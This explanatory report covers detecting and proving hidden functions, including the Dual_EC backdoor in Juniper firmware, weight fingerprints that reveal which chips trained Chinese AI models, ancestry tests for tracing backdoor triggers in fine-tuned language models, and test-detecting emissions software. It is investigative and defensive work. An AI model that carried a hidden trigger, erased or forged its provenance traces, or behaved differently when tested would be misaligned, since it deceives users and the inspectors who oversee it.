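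Dual_EC uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians have a way of adding such points together, and s·P means P added to itself s times. Calculating s·P from s is easy, but with large numbers nobody can practically work back from s·P to s. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state, and at each step calculates

output = x(s·Q)
next state = x(s·P)

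where x takes the first coordinate of a point. Someone who gets to choose Q can pick a secret number d and calculate the Q for which P = d·Q. An eavesdropper who sees an output can recover the point s·Q from its coordinate. The owner of d then multiplies this point by d:

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

This gives the generator's next state, and with it every later output.

The same trick works with powers of ordinary numbers. Let P be 10 and Q be 5, and after each calculation keep only the remainder from dividing by 23. Whoever chose the 5 knows that d is 3, because 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows d can calculate 17³, which also leaves 14, and then predict the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. Anyone could find d by trial with numbers this small, but not with the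 256-bit numbers in Dual_EC.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the standard's constants could have done this, but they didn't claim that anyone had. In 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, and suspicion fell on Dual_EC. Juniper said that year that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own Q and passed Dual_EC's output through a second, secure generator.

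In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues compared successive versions of the firmware and showed that this was wrong. Earlier code had already set the counter for the second generator's loop to its final value, so the loop never ran and ScreenOS used Dual_EC's output directly.

They also found that the 2008 release that introduced Dual_EC lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, the random number that a firewall sends unencrypted at the start of each VPN connection. Dual_EC drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output and releases the other 240, or 30 bytes. An eavesdropper who saw only 20 bytes would have had to guess the 96 missing bits. With 32 bytes, the eavesdropper has all 30 released bytes of one output, needs to try at most 65,536 values for the 16 dropped bits, and can use the two extra bytes to recognise the right one.

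In 2012 somebody replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. To confirm what this made possible, Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q, for which they knew d, into the firmware and decrypted a VPN connection from recorded traffic alone.

The firmware establishes what changed and in which version, but several parties may have acted on the same few lines of code.

| Change to ScreenOS | Deliberate? | By whom? | Used? |
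|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q (2008) | The choice of generator was, but nobody has shown that it was meant as a backdoor | Juniper, reportedly because the Pentagon insisted | Unknown |
| Replacement of Q (2012) | Almost certainly | Not publicly established | Unknown, and listening in would leave no trace on the firewall |
| Fixed administrator's password (a later release) | Yes | Not publicly established | Unknown, and an intruder could delete the login records |

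Nobody can tell from the original Q whether someone knew its d. A designer can avoid this suspicion by deriving Q from a phrase with a hash function and publishing the phrase, but Juniper did not show how it had generated its point. The faulty loop is easy to explain as an ordinary mistake, and the longer random number as an ordinary design choice. Together they were exactly what an eavesdropper needed, which suggests intent but doesn't identify who was responsible.

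Juniper told members of Congress that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, Reuters reported in 2020. A year later Bloomberg attributed both the new constant and the password to hackers linked to the Chinese government, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation. Neither report included technical evidence that outsiders could check. If both reports are right, the hackers took over an NSA-designed weakness by changing a single constant. Juniper's first repair only restored the old Q, and the company didn't decide to remove Dual_EC until January 2016.

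### What a model's starting values reveal

Trained weights contain none of the server addresses, function names or version histories that help investigators trace firmware. Developers often disclose little. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its hosting platform and found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40% of them. But weights can carry traces of the processor on which a developer created them.

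Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used such traces in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. He concluded that six recent models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China. The work is the most detailed attempt so far to trace a model's origin from its published weights, though DePue was not looking for hidden functions.

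Before training, software fills a model with random starting values. A single number, the seed, determines the whole sequence, so the same seed and settings always give the same values. PyTorch, a common AI framework, saves time by dividing the work among many parallel workers, called threads. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff repeats in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

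The number of threads that share the work depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* explains that each unit runs 2,048 threads for large sets of weights. A Hopper chip divides the work among 270,336 threads and a B200 among 303,104, so the two chips put the same random numbers in different places.

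Training overwrites most of the starting values, but some survive. For example, a model's vocabulary can include tokens that never appear in the training text, and training may leave their rows of weights unchanged. DePue collected surviving values and searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced them, then tested the results on weights left out of the search.

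With so many combinations, some will match fairly well by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it, so chance does not plausibly explain them.

DePue also repeated the process on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Of the other 24 rows, 16 matched closely and training had partly altered eight, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A Hopper H100 reproduced none of the rows exactly. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and the B300 failed. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that DePue tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

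The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models it covered whose developers had publicly disclosed it. Zero errors in 24 cases is still consistent with a true error rate as high as about 12% at 95% confidence, and DePue could look up the answers. The exact matches on real chips are much stronger evidence for the models that have them.

### How far the hardware evidence goes

Certain AMD chips can produce the same layout. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and when DePue ran one with only 148 or 152 of them active, it reproduced the Blackwell patterns. However, AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes round the same calculation differently, and this distinguished them in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 377 surviving values for which the two chips' results differed, 363 matched Nvidia's, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither. DePue could not use rounding to rule out AMD for the other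 five models, but considers it very unlikely, because the developers would have had to run a whole cluster of chips with about half their processing units inactive. The United States restricts exports of the AMD chip to China too.

A developer can create a model's starting values on one type of chip and train it on another. Estimates of how many Blackwell chips each model needed assume that the same hardware did both, and they are far less certain than the match itself. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue's best estimate is 1,000–1,500 chips, with a range of 250–4,500. For Kimi K3, the analysis gives 2,000–3,000, while the Russian news report of 13 November gave 4,500.

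The values also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developers got access to them. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in an offshore data centre, which Chinese companies often use. Unemployment Labs does not claim that anyone broke export rules.

A developer who expects this test can defeat it by overwriting the unused rows before release. Earlier in 2026, according to Deccan Herald, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the evidence. DePue found no readable pattern in the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek removed the evidence or that the software changed. A developer could in principle also forge the pattern, since a program can place the numbers as another chip would. DeepSeek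 had no obvious reason to fake evidence that it used restricted chips, but someone trying to blame a rival for a backdoored model might have a reason to forge the pattern.

Outsiders have only partly checked the findings. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, according to DePue, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but DePue did not name them. Soha also says the code is public, but that the accompanying data did not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro as of 14 November. Kasanmascheff, however, writes that the scripts and test data are available to reviewers on request. Soha reports that no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

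### Tracing a model's ancestors

Starting values can also link one model to another. DePue recovered the same seed from Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, which suggests that Moonshot made the second by training the first further. The six models therefore may not come from six separate training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code combines weights from the Hopper period with a small part that matches a B200 or B300, so one file can contain parts with different origins.

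A shared seed is some evidence that two models share training, but it isn't proof, because programmers often reuse seeds between projects. DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash also have the same seed, although their starting layouts came from different generations of chip.

*SeedPrints*, a method for identifying a model's ancestry, uses a different trace of the starting values. Even before training, a language model tends to favour some tokens over others because of the random numbers it started with. *SeedPrints* found that these preferences remain measurable throughout training, and it uses a statistical test to decide whether two models began from the same values. In experiments on models built like Llama and Qwen, it could distinguish models that differed only in their random seed. Earlier fingerprints relied on features that emerge only after a lot of training, and the paper found them unreliable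 for models that had gone through further large-scale pre-training.

An inspector who finds a backdoor in a fine-tuned model can use such a test to identify the public model it came from, then try the trigger on that model. If the trigger works, the firm that fine-tuned the model may have inherited the backdoor without knowing. If it doesn't, someone probably added the backdoor later, though that could be the firm, a supplier of training data, or whoever uploaded the altered file. The public model could also contain a weak version of the backdoor that further training strengthened, so the inspector should measure how often the trigger works on each model.

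The name on a download page doesn't show who planted a hidden function either. An American firm may sell a model that began as a Chinese one, or the other way round. Cisco (2026) argues that a publisher's home country matters for deciding which laws apply and who is accountable, but that it doesn't show the publisher built the model independently. Cisco suggests that buyers ask for a list of the models and data that went into a product, and check the list with technical tests. Anyone can alter a public model, so finding the original developer's fingerprint in the weights is not evidence that the original developer planted the function.

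These tests also can't trace a behaviour that a model learned from another model's answers, because the new model keeps the fingerprint of its own starting values. An investigator would need the training record to trace it.

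## Proving or refuting a hidden function in public

Customers, regulators and judges usually take no part in an inspection, so they need a way to check what the inspector says. The inspector may be a competitor, a rival government or a firm that sells security products, and the maker has an interest in denying the findings. The most useful evidence is therefore what other people can reproduce. Anyone can reproduce DePue's analysis of Chinese models by downloading the weights and renting the chips.

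### What lets outsiders check a claim

A claim is easiest to check if outsiders can obtain the product themselves. If the accuser has the only sample, nobody can rule out that the accuser altered it or that someone else did in transit. There was little room for this doubt about the backdoor in Zbtlink's routers, because the company offered the firmware on its own download page.

Published hashes let both sides confirm they are examining the same file. Without them, a maker can answer every finding by saying it concerns another version.

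A repeatable test needs exact instructions, a predicted result and a clean product for comparison. For a router, the test can be as simple as connecting it to an isolated network and watching which server it contacts. A language model's answers vary, so the inspector also has to publish the settings and the number of attempts. If a model gives the suspicious answer to 96% of prompts with the trigger and none without it, ten prompts of each kind are enough. If the rates are 30% and 20%, a tester needs about 300 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

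Someone with no stake in the outcome should then repeat the examination, preferably on a separately obtained sample, because two laboratories that examine the same tampered board will reach the same wrong conclusion about the product.

An intelligence agency often can't meet these standards. It may have learned of a backdoor from an informant or an intercepted message, and publishing the evidence could expose the source. It may also prefer to keep watching the attackers, who would stop using the backdoor if they knew about the discovery.

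To protect its trade secrets, a maker that shares its source code or chip layout usually requires inspectors to keep it confidential. The inspectors can then publish their conclusions, but not the parts of the code or layout that support them.

Detailed inspection also destroys the chip. A second laboratory can study the first one's photographs, but it has to take apart another chip to repeat the work. If only one chip in 10,000 contains the change, the second chip will almost certainly be clean, so finding nothing in it would be little evidence that the first was clean too. Inspectors can reduce the problem by inviting the maker and an independent observer to watch, and by keeping other chips from the same delivery under seal.

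The evidence was very uneven across four well-known disputes about Volkswagen's diesel cars, Polish trains made by Newag, servers from the American company Supermicro, and Nvidia's AI chips.

| | Sample available to outsiders | Published test | Second examination | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, the cars were on sale | Road and laboratory measurements, later firmware analysis | Yes, by regulators and other researchers | Admission |
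| Newag | Only to train operators and their contractors | Description of the locks and their conditions | Partial, through operators' own experience | Denial |
| Supermicro | Ordinary boards, but no board shown to be altered | None | None of an altered board | Denial |
| Nvidia | Chips were on sale, but the accuser named no function to look for | None | None | Denial |

### Volkswagen's emissions software

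In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens met the limit on rollers in a laboratory. The BMW generally met the limit on the road too, so the instruments weren't simply reading too high outdoors.

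These measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars in 2015 and still found excessive emissions. That September, after regulators had refused to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised emissions tests. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected, and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

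Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism that year in *How They Did It*. An official test follows a fixed speed schedule, so a car under test has covered a predictable distance d(t) after t seconds. Volkswagen's firmware stored pairs of curves, L and U, and checked whether

L(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ U(t)

The firmware could keep the emissions controls at full strength as long as the car stayed between the curves of at least one pair, and could switch to a dirtier mode once the car had gone outside every pair. Contag and colleagues wrote software to search for such checks and found signs of them in 406 of 926 firmware images.

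Outsiders had an unusual advantage because the condition that made the car behave well was a published government test. They could switch the car between its two behaviours without reading any code, which nobody could do with a backdoor triggered by a secret 64-bit value.

### The locks in Newag's trains

In 2022 several of Newag's Impuls trains would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired members of the Polish security research group Dragon Sector, who copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it. According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, an early version of the software disabled a train that had stood still for ten days. A later version raised the limit to 21 days and also compared the train's GPS position with the locations of known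 workshops. One batch of trains switched off while passing through an ordinary station, stranding the passengers.

Bankier.pl's *Śledczy w siedzibie Newagu. Awarie Impulsów pod lupą prokuratury* reports that Dragon Sector examined 30 trains and found only six without hidden locks. One train was set to fail after a million kilometres. Pressing a combination of buttons in the cab and on the computer screen would restart a locked train, which is hard to reconcile with an accidental fault.

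Another train locked itself on 21 November and again on 21 December, each time recovering on the first of the next month. A program would do this if it checked separately whether the day was at least 21 and the month at least 11. Woźniak points out in *Newag admits* that an independent workshop was due to service this train in November 2021.

Few people have access to a train to check such findings, but the operators' experience supports them. Newag had blamed faulty servicing by SPS, yet two trains locked in the same way while still waiting to be sent to SPS. Another operator got around the GPS lock by disconnecting the receiver. Gizmodo reports that several operators corroborated the researchers' account, including one in Warsaw that had recorded a matching case. Poland's computer emergency response team also judged the conclusions trustworthy, according to Woźniak.

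Newag denies programming the locks. It told Woźniak that its source code contains no such function, and has suggested that competitors tampered with the trains. But in its copyright lawsuit, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. It has a legal reason to say this, because the EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no errors, since they left the software unchanged. The researchers had unlocked the trains by changing stored settings.

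The statement in the lawsuit clears Dragon Sector of adding the locks but doesn't establish who did. A test of binary equivalence could help. An independent expert would build the software from Newag's source code and compare the result with the trains' binaries. If they matched, the locks would have to be in that source or in something the build added. If they didn't match, investigators could focus on the differences.

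Newag's lawsuit in Warsaw went to trial in August 2024, and the judge rejected the company's request to hold the trial in private. Newag is claiming over 6.4 million złoty in that case for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and over 5.1 million in a case in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Neither court had ruled by March 2026, when Spider's Web published *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła*. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. Prosecutors opened two criminal investigations, one after a report from Poland's Internal Security Agency and the other at the request of Newag, which says hackers attacked it.

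### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards during manufacture. The chips allegedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to Ynet's summary, the chips let outsiders enter systems and bypass security measures without the owners' knowledge. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous people and described the chips as not much bigger than a grain of rice. It did not present an altered board, an X-ray of one or a recording of its network traffic.

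Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. Apple told Congress that it had never found malicious chips in its servers and had not contacted the FBI about any. Such a specific denial is more credible than a general assurance because a single e-mail or invoice could disprove it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro then hired an investigations firm, which examined a sample of current and older boards and found no malicious hardware. However, Supermicro paid for the examination, and a sample could miss a few altered boards sent to chosen customers.

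Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021, citing more than 50 people. The report described altered start-up firmware that the Pentagon had supposedly found in its servers in 2010, malware that had reached Intel through a Supermicro update site, and a long FBI investigation. Supermicro called the story a mixture of inaccurate old allegations. Bloomberg again released no board or firmware image, although a firmware image would have been easy to share and could have been inspected repeatedly without damage.

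Secrecy could explain the lack of a sample if investigators took every altered board and classified the results. This explanation is less convincing for the original claim, because almost 30 private companies would have had boards, photographs or repair records, and nobody has produced any in the eight years since. The story is plausible, because the attack is technically possible and the NSA's interceptions show that governments do tamper with servers. But the published evidence gives no good reason to believe that the chips existed as described.

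### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and said that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no test result and identified no command, circuit or network message that another laboratory could look for.

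Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that backdoors would give hackers a dangerous opening. Nvidia has not proved its denial either, but the regulator had given it nothing specific to refute.

The lawmakers' calls were real. Eleven weeks earlier, eight members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). To detect chips smuggled into China, the bill would require makers to include location-verification technology in AI chips before exporting them.

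Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to do this. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, then

distance from the server ≤ c·t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 900 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. Someone who had extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine near Singapore answer instead. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticises the draft law for not specifying what happens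 if a chip's protected area is compromised.

A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). In November the Senate was considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill. The version described in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) also accepts site inspections or sworn statements to establish a chip's location, and would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip.

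The American semiconductor trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

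Nvidia already sells software that does part of what the bill would require. Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud companies must use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

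None of this shows that the H20 contained a backdoor in 2025, because the ability to build a function isn't evidence that it was built, and a location check that Nvidia documents isn't hidden. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned the feature as optional software, first for its Blackwell chips, and was still exploring support for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20. If so, the H20 probably had no finished location service when the regulator asked about it, though this account comes largely from Nvidia and people familiar with the work.

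The proposals do make Chinese suspicion of future chips more reasonable. Foster plans another bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. Whoever controlled the licences could stop a chip from working, much as the Chinese regulator feared. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling a customer's chips over export rules. CSIS warns that badly designed controls could damage trust in American chips, although the Chip Security Act would require the commerce secretary to ensure that the new mechanisms create no exploitable flaws.

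Required location checks would also make inspection harder. If a chip has no need to contact its maker, any attempt to do so is evidence of a hidden function. Once encrypted messages to the maker are routine, a buyer has to find out whether they contain anything else. Nvidia said in 2025 that it planned to publish the source code of Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install. That would help buyers inspect the program, but not the chip's own firmware.

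### What a supplier can offer instead of proof

An accuser can prove that a hidden function exists with one working demonstration, but a supplier trying to prove that there is none would have to rule out every possible function, trigger and altered unit. Tests cover only the inputs tried, and formal proofs cover only the properties specified. The mathematician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. Real devices have limited memory, so a tester could in principle check every possible state, but there are far too many.

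A supplier can make narrower statements that others can test. A buyer with a screwdriver and an X-ray machine can check the claim "This inverter contains no radio except the listed Wi-Fi chip", whereas "Our products are secure" is almost impossible to check. Similarly, a chipmaker can publish a full list of the commands its product accepts, so that anyone who finds another command can prove the list false.

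The supplier can also give inspectors source code and reproducible builds, and let them choose units from ordinary deliveries instead of picking the samples itself. It matters who selects and pays the inspectors. Customers could jointly fund and appoint the laboratory, and the contract could let the laboratory publish its methods and negative results without the supplier's approval.

Some assurances work even if an inspection misses something. A contract can make the supplier pay for damage caused by an undisclosed function, though this does little to deter a company acting on its government's orders. A buyer can also run a device without any connection to the supplier.

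### Whether to tell the maker first

Researchers who find an accidental flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw, because until then a public description helps attackers more than users. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The maker can also correct the researchers' mistakes. Tarlogic might have avoided calling the ESP32's debugging commands a backdoor if it had first discussed with Espressif who could send them.

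If the maker built the function deliberately, the same warning gives it time to destroy evidence. It can withdraw old firmware, shut down the server that devices contact, or remove the function in an update described as routine maintenance. Volkswagen's conduct shows that the risk is realistic. Its employees misled regulators for more than a year after the road tests. In its 2017 plea agreement, the company admitted that a software update it had presented as an improvement also helped cars detect more precisely when they were not being tested.

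Immediate publication lets users disconnect the product and lets other researchers collect samples before they disappear. VulnCheck chose this course with Zbtlink, without telling the maker. However, criminals learn of the backdoor at the same time, and many owners of cheap routers never read security news. There is little reason to wait if users can make the router safe themselves, for example by blocking one server address, but early publication leaves them exposed if only a new binary from the maker can remove the backdoor.

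Researchers rarely know at the start whether a function was deliberate, so it makes sense to secure the evidence before telling anyone who could destroy it. They can buy several units from ordinary shops, copy the firmware, and ask a second team to repeat the test. Securing evidence early matters most when a model runs on the seller's servers, because the seller can replace it and outsiders have no copy. Researchers can also publish a hash of their report, with some random text added so that nobody can guess the contents. When the report comes out, the hash proves that they wrote it before the maker responded.

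They can then inform a regulator, a national response team or the largest customers before the maker, or inform everyone, including the maker, at once, as the British centre normally did with flaws in Huawei's equipment. Dragon Sector took its findings to the Polish authorities before presenting them at a conference in December 2023. Its members were still sued personally, so researchers also need legal advice before they publish, especially if they had to decompile the maker's software.
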